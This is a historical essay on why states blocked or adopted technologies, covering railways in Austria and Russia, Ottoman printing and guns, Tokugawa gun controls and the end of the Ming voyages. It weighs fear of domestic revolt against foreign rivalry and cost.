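Francis accepted horse-drawn railways. His government licensed one from Budweis, in southern Bohemia, in 1824, as Yoko Sasaki recounts in a history of Austria's first steam railway company. By 1835, according to Khusainov's figures, Austria had slightly more track than Britain. All of it must have been for horses, since no steam line had permission yet. Not everyone in the dynasty shared Francis's fears. According to Klein's *Von den Anfängen des Eisenbahnbaues in Österreich*, his brother, Archduke Johann, was a friend of Riepl and had strikingly similar plans for railways.

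Francis died in 1835, and his successor, Ferdinand, granted the Rothschild application in March 1836. The company called itself the Kaiser Ferdinands-Nordbahn (Emperor Ferdinand Northern Railway). Its first trains from Vienna reached Brno in July 1839, covering about 130 km in four and a half hours. In the 1840s the state began building main lines itself, and in August 1845 it opened one from Olomouc to Prague.

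Acemoglu and Robinson write that after Francis's death the government under Metternich, the leading minister, "kept to the same policies". That can't be true of railways, though it may be true of factories and serfdom.

Austria's best-known refusal of a new technology delayed the steam railway by about six years. Francis refused in 1830, when revolutions broke out in Paris and Brussels and the first steam railway between two large cities, from Liverpool to Manchester, had only just opened. By 1836 the alarm over revolution had faded, and it was clear from England and Belgium that railways could be profitable. The threats to the dynasty had otherwise changed little and Metternich was still in office, so the reversal probably owed much to the change of emperor and to better evidence about the technology.

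### Cost, terrain and capital

The most common technical argument against Russian railways was the climate. M. G. Destrem, an influential engineer in the transport department, argued in the early 1830s that rails would be very hard to lay on ground that was alternately wet, frozen and dry, and that snow and floods would stop the trains. He added that Russian trade did not need speed. But in 1835 a commission of engineers decided, after two weeks' work, that climate was no obstacle. The Tsarskoye Selo line soon proved them right by running steadily and making money, so climate explains very little about Russian railway policy after 1837.

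Distance explains more of the delay in building railways. Russia's obvious first main line was longer than all the track in Germany in 1840 and needed 184 bridges, according to *The First Main Line in Russia* (Levin, 2021). A British or Belgian company could start with 20 or 40 km between busy towns and use the profits to extend the line, but Russia had few such routes. Austria's early lines were shorter, but its route to the Adriatic had to cross the Alps, and engineers did not finish the first Alpine crossing until 1854.

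Russia was also short of money. The government borrowed 42 million guilders abroad to fight the Ottomans in 1828 and another 40 million after the Polish uprising of 1831. The treasury's debt to the state's own Loan Bank nearly tripled between 1826 and 1833. Kankrin's rule was to keep spending within the state's ordinary income and avoid new loans, especially foreign ones. Kolpakov rightly concludes that the minister's position had some basis. Even a finance minister with no fear of revolution might have opposed railways for financial reasons.

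But the government also turned some capital away. Around 1841 two Leipzig bankers offered to form a company to build the Moscow line if the state would guarantee shareholders a return of 4% a year. Nicholas preferred to build it with state money. After his death the government guaranteed private investors 5%, and foreign money poured in. Guarantees, which later ended the shortage of capital, had therefore been an option for more than a decade. Nicholas may have had financial reasons to refuse, since the treasury had to cover companies' losses and the companies had little reason to avoid them. But his wish to keep the railway in government hands was at least part of the reason.

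Poverty, distance and reasonable doubts about railways can explain why Russia started building them late. They explain less convincingly why it kept rejecting private proposals once the first line was profitable.

### The Crimean War and 1848

When Nicholas's reign ended in 1855, Russia had 980 versts (about 1,045 km) of railway, 1.5% of the world's track. It had built fewer than 60 km a year since 1837. Under his successor, Alexander II, the pace rose to roughly 330 km a year between 1855 and 1867, and to about 1,600 km a year over the next ten years. Alexander also freed the serfs, reformed the courts and encouraged industry.

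Defeat in the Crimean War is an obvious explanation for Russia's turn to railways. Russia had lost on its own Black Sea coast to enemies who came by ship, and its government had refused railways to that coast. Acemoglu and Robinson think Alexander II saw, probably correctly, that backward technology left Russia open to attack. On this reading, competition with foreign powers outweighed the government's fear that railways would threaten its rule.

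But the ruler also changed during the war. Nicholas died in 1855, and Alexander, who had chaired the committee on the Moscow railway since 1842, might have built more railways even after a victory. The war also left the treasury empty, which pushed him towards the private investors who produced the boom. The Crimean War is therefore weaker evidence about railways than it first appears. It is better evidence about the wider reforms, because an interest in railways is unlikely to explain why Alexander freed the serfs.

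Foreign rivalry already mattered before 1855. Nicholas I had valued railways for moving troops since 1835. Defeat in the Crimean War probably made the government willing to accept more risk at home in order to have a whole network.

In Austria, the shock was domestic. Revolution spread across the empire in 1848 and drove Metternich from office. The government then freed the peasants from their feudal obligations and, in the 1850s, vigorously promoted industry. Keeping the economy backward had not kept the regime safe, so the government had much less reason to resist industrialization. Emancipation also cut the feudal income that landowners had been protecting. If the revolution is why policy changed, domestic unrest can make a frightened government modernize, just as foreign rivals can.

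For railways, though, 1848 is too late to be the turning point, because Austria had already been building them for more than a decade. It lifted restrictions on different technologies at different times, and it accepted trains, which were useful to the army, well before it stopped worrying about factory workers.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the combined pressure of the 1848 revolution and the rapid industrialization of Britain and France helped win Prussia's elite over to industrialization. The landowning Junkers formed an alliance with industrialists in the 1850s and kept their political power while industry grew.

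### Were the rulers right to be afraid?

In the short run, railways helped rulers more than rebels. According to Shirres, the Warsaw–Vienna line was first used to carry Russian troops against the Hungarian uprising, which they helped Austria crush in 1849. The line, which Nicholas had built for his army, thus helped save the Habsburgs, whose late emperor had thought railways would bring revolution.

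Austrian planners still planned for revolts when they built stations. Vienna's East Station had to be low so that the guns of the nearby Arsenal would have a clear line of fire to targets in the city centre, according to *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, an online history of the monarchy's railways.

The amount of track in a country was also a poor predictor of revolution in 1848. Britain had the most track and Russia had almost none, and neither had a revolution. Revolutions did break out in Austria and the German states, which had amounts in between.

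The fears look better founded when judged over fifty years, especially the fear of factories. Industry grew quickly in Russia after the Crimean War and created the urban working class that Nicholas I's officials had dreaded. A wave of strikes in 1902 and 1903 led to the revolution of 1905. That October, railway workers stopped most of the network, other workers joined them in a general strike, and Nicholas II had to promise an elected parliament.

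But the strikers never fully closed the line between St Petersburg and Moscow. When workers in Moscow took up arms in December, a guards regiment took that line from the capital and put down the uprising.

Industry was not the only cause of the 1905 revolution, since Russia had just lost another war, to Japan. Without railways and factories, Russia would presumably have lost wars more often, and defeat also endangered the dynasty. It is therefore unclear whether blocking industry would have kept the tsars safer, even though they were right about what it would do. The benefits also came well before the danger. Alexander II gained the revenue and the troop trains during his own reign, while his grandson faced the general strike. A tsar therefore had good reason to build if he thought mainly of his own lifetime, but more reason to hesitate if he thought of the dynasty.

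## Printing and firearms in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman sultans, who ruled the Balkans, Anatolia and most of the Arab lands from Istanbul, accepted one foreign invention, the gun, much faster than another, the printing press. Their soldiers were using guns within a few decades of first encountering them. But no sultan approved printing in Arabic script, which Muslims then used for Turkish as well as Arabic, until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg.

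Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, the Habsburg envoy in Istanbul, wrote in a 1560 letter that no nation was readier than the Turks to adopt useful foreign inventions, and he gave cannons and mortars as examples. But he said they refused to print because they thought their scriptures would stop being scriptures if they were printed (quoted in Pearse 2009, *Printing banned by Islam?*).

The Ottoman sultans welcomed guns, but they may never have banned printing. This casts doubt on the common conclusion that they welcomed what strengthened their armies and banned what might weaken their rule. A general dislike of foreign things can't explain why guns and printing fared differently either.

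### One theory for guns and books

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) uses one model to explain why rulers suppress some technologies and embrace others. A ruler takes a share of what the country produces, and the size of the share depends on how readily people pay. Soldiers can frighten them into paying, while preachers and local notables can persuade them that the ruler deserves the money. A new technology may therefore change both the country's output and the ruler's share of it.

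Suppose the country produces 100 and the ruler collects 20% (the figures are invented). Guns protect trade and win new provinces, which raises output to 110, and better-armed tax collectors raise the ruler's share to 22%, so revenue rises from 20 to 24.2. Printing might also raise output to 110, but if it weakened the preachers and the ruler's share fell to 17%, revenue would drop to 18.7. The ruler would then ban the press if enforcing the ban cost less than 1.3. If only some uses of the press did the damage, the ruler might do better still by banning only those.

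Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler, the ruler in this model cannot lose the throne and fears only a fall in revenue.

The military history fits well. The Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s, and by the mid-fifteenth century their armies had more firepower than their European and Asian opponents. By the mid-sixteenth century, most of the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried guns. Soldiers also collected many of the taxes. But the government was selective about whom it armed. Provincial cavalrymen got firearms later, partly because early guns were awkward to use on horseback and partly because the government wanted to limit the spread of weapons in the countryside. It had reason to be careful about armed men, since janissaries helped overthrow Selim III in 1807 after he built a new European-style army.

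The argument about printing depends on the religious scholars. The sultan appointed the chief jurist, the *şeyhülislam*, and preachers delivered the Friday sermon in his name. Scholars could even raise his income directly, as when the sixteenth-century chief jurist Ebu's-su'ud ruled that a tithe, literally a tenth, could lawfully be as much as half the crop.

These scholars taught face to face. A student read a text aloud, showed the teacher that he understood it, and so earned the authority to pass it on. Coşgel and colleagues argue that cheap books would have let people learn without a teacher, and that the scholars' endorsement of the sultan would then have had less influence.

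European rulers had less to lose from printing, because they had depended less on the Church since the late thirteenth century. French kings largely controlled the papacy while it was at Avignon (1309–1377), and the new universities ended the Church's control over book production. A ban would also have been harder to enforce, since a printer expelled by one prince could work for another. By 1480 western Europe had more than 110 presses. Rulers and bishops persecuted printers, some of whom died for publishing Protestant books, but they mostly tried to suppress particular books rather than printing itself.

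According to this account, the Ottoman scholars had lost much of their standing by the 1720s. Corruption had spread, and a few families were passing the top posts among themselves. Local notables, who collected taxes under lifetime contracts, had become another source of support for the sultan. Printing therefore threatened him less, and he allowed it.

This explanation is hard to test because nobody has measured how much legitimacy the scholars supplied in 1480 or 1727. The paper also suggests that the sultans had seen what printed pamphlets did to the Church during the Reformation. That might explain why a ban lasted, but not why it began, because the Reformation started in 1517 and the supposed decrees date from 1515 and earlier.

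### The decrees nobody has seen

According to the usual account, Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in the 1480s, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Some writers date the first ban to 1483 and others to 1485, while *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing*, on the reference website History of Information, gives 1484.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017) treats the Ottoman ban on printing as a rumour that began in early modern Europe, spread to Ottoman writers in the nineteenth century and came to be accepted as fact in the twentieth. Her former teacher, Blair (2023), recounts in *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* that Schwartz began looking for evidence of the ban while reading for a graduate exam, when she came across a casual mention of a ban in 1485 and could not remember ever having seen such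 a decree.

The earliest source she found was a 1584 book by André Thevet, a French friar and geographer writing a century after the supposed ban. Thevet cited no document. He had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and the real author of his book on the New World had sued him. His claim also differed from the modern one. According to the translation that Pearse quotes from Schwartz, Thevet wrote that the sultans had forbidden Turks to *use* printed books.

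The story survived because it suited both European writers, who took it as proof of Eastern backwardness, and nineteenth-century Ottoman historians, who could present the arrival of printing as the start of a modern age. In 1911 the historian Mystakidis wrote about the edict in a Turkish historical journal. Five years later another contributor pointed out that the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553, so Mystakidis could not have seen it, but textbooks kept repeating the claim.

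The gap in the archives weakens both sides, since a real decree of 1483 would probably be missing too. But without a surviving decree, the case for the ban depends on Thevet, and a much better witness contradicted him. Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian who knew the language and had been a prisoner of the Ottomans, wrote that the common belief in a prohibition was wrong. He said the Turks refrained from printing to protect the copyists' livelihoods.

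Schwartz found only two surviving decrees by sultans about printing in the period, and neither is a ban. In the first, from 1588, Murad III ordered officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. People had been forcing open their shipments and taking the goods for little or nothing. The Medici press in Rome printed this decree at the back of its Arabic edition of Euclid in 1594, so some accounts describe it as permission to sell that book, although Murad did not mention it. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, writes that Murad used the same decree to ban imports of the Qur'an, but its text contains nothing about the Qur'an.

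Murad's decree is also hard to reconcile with the legitimacy theory. If the danger was that Muslims would learn from printed books without a teacher, imported books posed the same danger, though there were few of them. But two favorable decrees don't prove that there were no hostile ones. Publishers reprinted both because they helped sell books, and nobody had the same reason to reprint a ban.

### The presses that did exist

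Two Jewish brothers, refugees from Spain, opened a printing press in Istanbul in 1493. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, found no record that any of these presses needed the sultan's permission.

The Ottoman government sometimes acted against Greek and Armenian presses over what they printed. In January 1628, Janissaries wrecked a Greek press that was about to print a book attacking the Jesuits, who had persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701, officials closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic doctrine but left the other Armenian presses alone because, they noted, Armenians had long printed books.

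The evidence is better for a narrower rule, against Jews and Christians printing in Arabic letters. The French travellers Nicolas de Nicolay and Pierre Belon both reported it in the sixteenth century. Foreigners may have copied one another, but Sabev also cites Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector who had practical reasons to know the rule because he was planning to revive Jewish printing in Istanbul in 1634. Roman wrote that he would have to set an Arabic text in Hebrew type "because the Turks do not want it".

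Marsigli's testimony supports the same conclusion. He denied that any law forbade printing but reported that the Turks had turned down Christians and Jews who wanted to introduce it. Pearse concludes that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", whatever its legal form. That is probably too strong, since a few refusals to non-Muslims don't show whether a Muslim would have been refused. But there are too many reports of informal obstruction to ignore, and Schwartz's work does not rule it out.

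Any such rule had gaps by the end of the seventeenth century. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes poll-tax receipts from the 1690s printed in Arabic script from carved blocks. The receipts may be forgeries, but if the treasury ordered them, the state was printing for its own purposes a generation before it licensed anyone else. A Christian bishop also printed Arabic religious books in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711.

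### Müteferrika's licence

İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam who worked for the court, wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing in 1726. The next year Sultan Ahmed III gave him and a partner, Said Efendi, permission to print dictionaries and books on history, medicine, astronomy, geography, travel and logic, but not books on religious law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet or the interpretation of the Qur'an. The chief jurist approved on condition that scholars checked the proofs, and the sultan named three judges and the head of a Sufi lodge to oversee the work.

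In the decree, Ahmed explained that wars had destroyed many books and that copyists had grown careless, while a press could turn out thousands of accurate copies. He also promised that the technique would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". Coşgel and colleagues, who accept that the old edict is doubtful, take this line as a sign that Ahmed was lifting a serious restriction. A rhetorical flourish is weak evidence for that. Ahmed did not mention an earlier prohibition in the decree, and a printer can want a licence even where there has been no ban. The London Stationers, for example, held a royal monopoly although England had never banned the press.

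The exclusion of religious books better supports the theory, because it kept the scholars' own subjects out of print. But it also protected the copyists, who kept the trade in religious manuscripts.

Müteferrika's press issued its first book, a dictionary, in 1729 and its last in 1742. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* gives a total of 12,500 copies of seventeen works, though Sabev counts sixteen works. According to one report from the time, Müteferrika's heirs gave up the business because he left piles of unsold books. The Turkish writer Ekinci considers this account too pessimistic, since about 70% of the copies had sold by the time Müteferrika died. That is still fewer than 9,000 books sold in nearly two decades, in one of the largest empires in the world.

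### Other reasons not to print

Weak demand is the simplest alternative to suppression as an explanation for the slow spread of printing in the Ottoman Empire. As late as 1800, perhaps 2 or 3% of Ottoman subjects could read. In the 1670s the French scholar Antoine Galland saw an Istanbul bookseller fail to sell a printed copy of Avicenna's medical textbook, even though it was much cheaper than the manuscript versions. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 1,967 unsold copies of the Medici press's Euclid.

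These were foreign editions, however, and Muslim readers often distrusted them or found the lettering ugly. Coşgel and colleagues reply that the real market was in religious books, as it had been in Europe, and that the sultan kept Müteferrika out of it. The later figures support them only partly. The government allowed Islamic subjects in 1802, and presses published 278 books in the decade after 1831, 22% of them religious. Most of the growth thus came from other subjects, at a time when the state itself was printing schoolbooks and an official newspaper. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, likewise dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic within the empire to the nineteenth century.

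Copyists had a motive to resist printing. Marsigli put their number in Istanbul at 90,000, which is hard to believe, but even the 6,000 that İstanbul Tarihi reports would have been a sizeable lobby. In Acemoglu's terms, they were economic rather than political losers. A sultan who protected them might have been trying to avoid unrest or doing a favour to a respected trade. The scribes of Paris also fought the press, but delayed it by only about 20 years.

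It is less clear that the scholars resisted. Başaran (2023) shows in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* that scholars edited books for the press and often ran it, and that calligraphers designed its letters. But most of her evidence comes from the nineteenth century, and the scholars of 1500 may have felt differently.

Arabic type was also harder to cast and set than Latin type, because Arabic letters join up and change shape with their position. Müteferrika wrote that Ottoman statesmen had often considered a press but lacked people who knew the craft. However, Italian printers had managed Arabic type by 1514, and Jewish type-founders in Istanbul helped Müteferrika with his. The difficulty would have put off a printer who doubted that the books would sell, but it can hardly have stopped a government that wanted them, since the same government readily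 hired foreign gunsmiths.

### What the comparison can still show

The sultan bought the empire's guns, so their spread directly reflects his decisions. Books, by contrast, needed printers willing to risk their money and readers willing to pay, and without either there would be no presses, whatever the sultan thought. Slow uptake of printing is therefore poor evidence of suppression unless other evidence shows that the ruler stood in the way. Here, that evidence is limited to reports of a rule against Jews and Christians using Arabic type, some refusals, and the limits in the licence of 1727.

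Foreign rivals may explain why the sultans adopted firearms long before they sponsored printing, whether or not they feared printing. Those rivals gave them an urgent reason to buy cannons but, for a long time, no comparable reason to sponsor books. That changed in the late eighteenth century, when the empire was losing wars. The state then paid to print translations of French manuals on siege warfare, and in 1797 it opened a press in its military engineering school.

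The best-documented Ottoman controls on printing were selective and mostly concerned scripture. Officials confiscated imported Qur'ans well into the nineteenth century, and the first officially approved printed edition appeared only in 1874. This record is consistent with a government that wanted to protect a sacred text, and perhaps the men who interpreted it. It gives little support to the better-known claim that the dynasty rejected the printing press for nearly 250 years because it feared what its subjects might read.

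## Guns in Japan and ocean fleets in China

No foreign army seriously threatened Japan between 1600 and the mid-nineteenth century. Ming China (1368–1644) had dangerous neighbours on land, but no rival state could match its navy. Few large states have come closer to the situation described in the claim about AI. Japan is also famous for supposedly giving up guns after making some of the best in the world, and the Chinese court for no longer sending out fleets that had reached East Africa.

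### How Japan armed itself

According to the traditional story, the local lord on the island of Tanegashima bought two matchlock guns from Portuguese travellers who landed there in 1543, though pirates may have brought guns from Southeast Asia earlier. Within two years smiths in three places were copying the Portuguese guns. Japan's regional lords, the daimyo, were fighting a long civil war and soon ordered guns by the hundred.

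In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga won the battle of Nagashino with thousands of gunners, although historians now doubt the well-known story that the gunners fired in rotating volleys. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30% of its army. In the campaign of 1600 that decided the civil war, the lord of Sendai fielded 1,200 gunners, 850 spearmen and 200 archers.

Tokugawa Ieyasu won that war and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family governed from Edo, now Tokyo, until 1868. Many of the lords he had defeated kept their lands and soldiers, so the danger to the new regime came mainly from other members of the elite.

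### What the shoguns restricted

In 1607 Ieyasu made Nagahama, a gunsmithing centre near Kyoto, the only place authorized to make guns and gunpowder. Its smiths had to report orders to Edo before selling and could not travel to other provinces or share their methods. They later received a stipend whether or not they made any guns (Galindo García, 2026, *Tools and regalia*). The shoguns also made the lords spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched for guns entering the city and hostages leaving it.

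Foreign trade was another way for lords to get rich and buy arms, especially in western Japan. According to the USC U.S.-China Institute, from 1605 the shogunate banned ships that could carry more than 500 *koku* (roughly 75 tonnes of rice), which ruled out ocean-going vessels. In a series of edicts between 1633 and 1639, it stopped Japanese people from going abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it also feared. Dutch and Chinese merchants could still trade at Nagasaki, under close supervision.

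### Perrin's thesis

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made this history famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese learned to use guns as well as any Europeans, then voluntarily went back to swords, spears and bows. According to *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), his main explanation was that samurai had spent their lives mastering the sword and hated being at the mercy of quickly trained peasants with matchlocks. Perrin also thought that the Japanese associated guns with a foreign culture they despised, and that foreigners already considered Japan too strong to invade.

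According to an essay from the Nippon Foundation, Perrin hoped that Japan's experiment would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. He reasoned that if a country could abandon a decisive weapon it already had, then technology could be controlled. Watt, a historian, doubted that the example of a closed feudal society in a long peace could prove such a general claim.

### The guns that stayed

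Japanese historians reject the factual basis of Perrin's book. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their findings, which show that all classes continued to own guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had only 200. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain, in southern Japan, had 436 hunting guns, and by 1836 they had 586. Estimates for the whole country range from 150,000 to 200,000 guns.

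Villagers used these guns to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from crops. Officials usually treated a farmer's gun as the lord's property and lent it under licence, and the village could take it away from someone it didn't trust. But an ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that took up guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water.

The lords kept guns too, and the shogunate sometimes required them to. The lord of Mibu had to store 80 in case the shogunate needed them for a war. The samurai do not seem to have found guns shameful. They turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls, and shoguns hunted with guns and had them fired at New Year.

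Guns did become less important in Japan and stopped improving much, but the reason is disputed. The historian Conrad Totman thought that "Guns went out of style because war ended" (quoted in lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*). Peter Lorge similarly wrote that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. But Alexander Astroth argues that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making, and that once it had cut off the lords' supply, it no longer needed many new guns itself.

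Some of the production figures that should settle this are ambiguous. Writers often cite 53 large guns and 334 small ones for Nagahama in the seventeenth century. Galindo García treats these as totals for 1625 to 1673, or about eight guns a year, while Lupusyonderboy treats them as standing orders in alternate years, or more than 190 guns a year.

More useful figures come from Sakai, a port near Osaka, where smiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. This almost ninefold rise came after Ieyasu's controls of 1607, and the later figure dates from half a century into the peace. Neither Perrin's account nor a simple explanation based on peace would lead one to expect such a rise. Farmers' purchases seem to have been part of the reason, since new rules in 1657 recognized hunting and crop protection as legitimate uses and so created demand for licensed guns.

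By about 1700 Sakai's output had fallen to at most 500 guns a year. Gun-making declined most steeply in the years after the 1657 rules, which also let officials confiscate unlicensed guns, and after the shogun Tsunayoshi extended such rules to the whole country in the 1680s. Astroth is therefore probably right that regulation contributed to the decline. Peace also contributed a good deal, because guns last for decades and the country already had plenty.

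Some lords also evaded the controls. According to the Japanese transport ministry's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun-making near Nagahama and then set up his own gun works, which ran until the nineteenth century.

The shoguns adopted guns selectively. They licensed them for farmers, kept them for warriors and tried to stop the lords from stockpiling more. The limit on ships was closer to blocking, since it ruled out a whole class of useful vessels.

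More surprisingly, most Japanese guns in 1850 still worked like those of 1550, although smiths had made the barrels lighter and added screws to the locks. The Japanese had known since 1643 of the flintlock, which does not need a burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. It remained a curiosity, apparently without anyone having to ban it. Smiths had few permitted customers for a new design, and those customers had little reason to want anything better.

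### After the American warships

News that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War (1839–1842) worried Japanese officials before any hostile fleet reached Edo. The gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan introduced Western drill, and a few writers had been urging the government to adopt foreign weapons since the 1820s. But the shogunate was short of money, and it couldn't rearm the country without also arming lords it didn't trust.

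Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate lifted its limit on ship size that same year. By 1855 it planned to make 10,000 Western-style muskets at an armoury in Edo, according to lecture slides by Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo. From 1862 to 1867 it reorganized its army around riflemen, many of them conscripts, which undermined the samurai's reason for existing. The domains bought guns abroad, and records of one, Satsuma, list about 6,600 imported through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868.

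Two centuries without serious military competition had left Japan far behind. Hoya recounts that in 1865 Satsuma's lord watched a contest between old and new guns at 200 yards. His matchlock experts mostly missed a metal target about three feet across, and their occasional hits left faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader shot bullets halfway into the metal.

The shogunate had long feared that armed domains could overthrow it, but after 1853 it let them rearm because it could not defend the country alone. In 1866 riflemen from Chōshū, a domain in the far west, defeated the shogunate's forces. In 1868 Chōshū and Satsuma overthrew it in the emperor's name. Ieyasu had beaten the lords of both domains in 1600, and his controls were meant to contain them, among others.

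The new government, known as the Meiji government after the emperor's reign, adopted foreign technology and institutions to withstand stronger foreign states. This defensive modernization was one of the most thorough in history. The government abolished the domains in 1871, brought in conscription in 1873, and built railways and a national school system. In 1876 it took away the samurai's right to wear swords in public.

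Acemoglu and Robinson stress the foreign threat to Japan, and that threat explains the shogunate's military reforms fairly well. But foreign pressure also helped to remove the shogunate, and the most radical changes came from men who had just overthrown it and had much less to lose from reform.

### The end of the Ming voyages

In 1405 the Yongle emperor sent the eunuch Zheng He into the Indian Ocean with about 255 ships and 27,800 men. Zheng He led seven expeditions, the last of which returned in 1433, and the court never sent another. According to a Macmillan textbook, the government broke up all the remaining ships with three or more masts for timber after 1474.

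The emperors mostly wanted the voyages and their officials stopped them, so this was not really a case of a ruler renouncing a technology. *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu, 2023) attributes the conflict to how the court handled money. The palace, run by eunuchs, and the civil service drew on the same treasuries. Yongle let his eunuch commanders take money and goods from these treasuries to fit out the fleets, then kept the proceeds of the voyages under the eunuchs' control.

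Suppose that a voyage cost 100 and brought back goods worth 130 (invented figures). The empire as a whole gained 30, but the palace received the goods while the officials had to find the 100, perhaps by taking it from flood defences or famine relief. The officials could reasonably call the voyages ruinous even if they made a profit overall.

The timing fits Siu's account well. In 1421 lightning burned down three new palace halls. Yongle took this as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism. Officials criticized the voyages and he suspended them, but he jailed his opponents and ordered another voyage in 1424. He died that year, and his son, who owed his throne to the officials, cancelled the voyage. The next emperor, Yongle's grandson, was more like Yongle and sent out the seventh expedition soon after the death of the finance minister who had opposed it.

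In 1435 China's throne passed to an eight-year-old, and officials governed for him. They quickly abolished the post in charge of sea-going ships, converted or demolished vessels, and halted production of silk and porcelain for export. They also took over the treasuries, and in 1436 gave the emperor a separate allowance from the grain tax.

Siu thinks the voyages brought in more than they cost, but Everdell, in *A Global Mission Refused?*, a review of books on the subject, thinks very little of the return counted as profit or even revenue. On either view, little of the money went back to the officials who had to raise it. Everdell adds that Louise Levathes's popular history of the fleets describes something like a culture war between Confucian officials who distrusted merchants and a court party that favoured expansion. Distrust of trade and a wish to control the budget would both have given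 officials reason to oppose the voyages, so the two motives are hard to separate.

The Mongol frontier, another common explanation for the end of the voyages, better explains why they never resumed than why they stopped. Yongle moved the capital north to Beijing and led five campaigns into Mongolia, so the army competed with the fleet for money, but he paid for both at once. Officials dismantled the fleet more than a decade before the worst Mongol threat, in 1449, when the Mongols captured the emperor. He was the former child ruler, and as an adult he had begun to encourage overseas contacts again.

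The Chinese case also suggests that foreign rivals speed up only the technologies that help against them. An ocean-going fleet was useless against horsemen from the steppe, and no other navy was threatening China.

### The ban on private sailing

Fear of losing control at home does explain much of China's policy towards *private* ships. In 1371, long before Zheng He sailed, the first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade while pirates were raiding the coast and rebels were still resisting his new dynasty. Yongle enforced the ban partly to protect his own monopoly.

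In 1437 the court began to allow coastal fishing, and merchants took advantage of this to smuggle goods. Piracy grew along with the smuggling. In late 1449 a rebel named Huang Xiaoyang besieged Guangzhou, the main city of the south-east, with more than 300 ships. The court had good reason to fear armed sailors it didn't control, and it renewed its bans over the next decade, while the Mongols still threatened from the north.

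The bans worked badly. Many of the smugglers the government punished had links with local officials or military officers, who profited from the trade. From the 1540s large pirate fleets, mostly crewed by Chinese, ravaged the coast. In 1567, nearly two centuries after the first ban, the court legalized private overseas trade without being forced to by any foreign navy.

China kept developing firearms throughout this period. The Ming army was the first to use handguns on a large scale. In the sixteenth century it adopted the matchlock, which the general Qi Jiguang said China had got from the Japanese, and copied European cannon. The historian Tonio Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), argues that Chinese guns kept up with Europe's, or nearly so, until the eighteenth century and fell behind during an unusually peaceful period that began in about 1760. If he is right, the same empire stopped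 innovating when it stopped fighting, which is better evidence for the effect of rivalry than a comparison between China and Europe.

### Did division make Europe inventive?

Many scholars have generalized from these cases, arguing that Europe innovated because it was divided among competing states and China slowed down because it was united. They disagree about the mechanism.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that weapons improve through war, as rulers compete for a prize and their armies learn by using the weapons. Suppose two rulers are fighting over something worth 100, entering the war costs each of them 20, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total military effort. If a unit of effort costs each of them 1, both do best by making 25 units. Each then has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 50 −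 25 − 20 = 5, so both fight and their weapons improve.

Now suppose effort costs one ruler twice as much as the other. The best he can expect from fighting is a loss of about 9, so he stays out, the stronger ruler wins unopposed, and nobody learns anything. On this theory, peace under one dominant power stops military progress even if that power doesn't object to progress. Tokugawa Japan fits the theory very well. Guns spread and tactics improved while the lords were evenly matched, and progress stalled after one of them won.

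Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, puts more weight on ideas. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that European thinkers could escape a hostile ruler by moving to a neighbouring state, while letters and books carried their work across borders, creating a single market for ideas despite Europe's many governments. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's failure to rebuild a single empire after Rome made modern growth possible. Explorers also benefited from Europe's political division. A Chinese admiral had only one court to ask for support, but Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

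In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that China faced a severe threat from one direction, the steppe, which favoured a single large state with its forces concentrated near the frontier. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, which a single distant capital would have handled badly. On this view, China's unity was a response to a foreign rival, so being united did not mean being free of rivals.

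The main objection to this argument is that political division has often failed to produce much innovation. Europe was fragmented for about a thousand years before it industrialized, and India had many competing states for long periods but did not industrialize first. China was also highly inventive under a single dynasty, the Song (960–1279). Defenders can reply that the Song faced powerful northern states and improved gunpowder weapons while fighting them, but much of its progress was in farming, printing and trade.

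Other historians think economics matters more. Mark Elvin argued that Chinese farming had become so productive with abundant labour that labour-saving machines were rarely profitable. Kenneth Pomeranz's account of why Europe pulled ahead stressed Britain's conveniently located coal and Europe's access to American land. Everdell notes that Pomeranz gave the Ming voyages little space.

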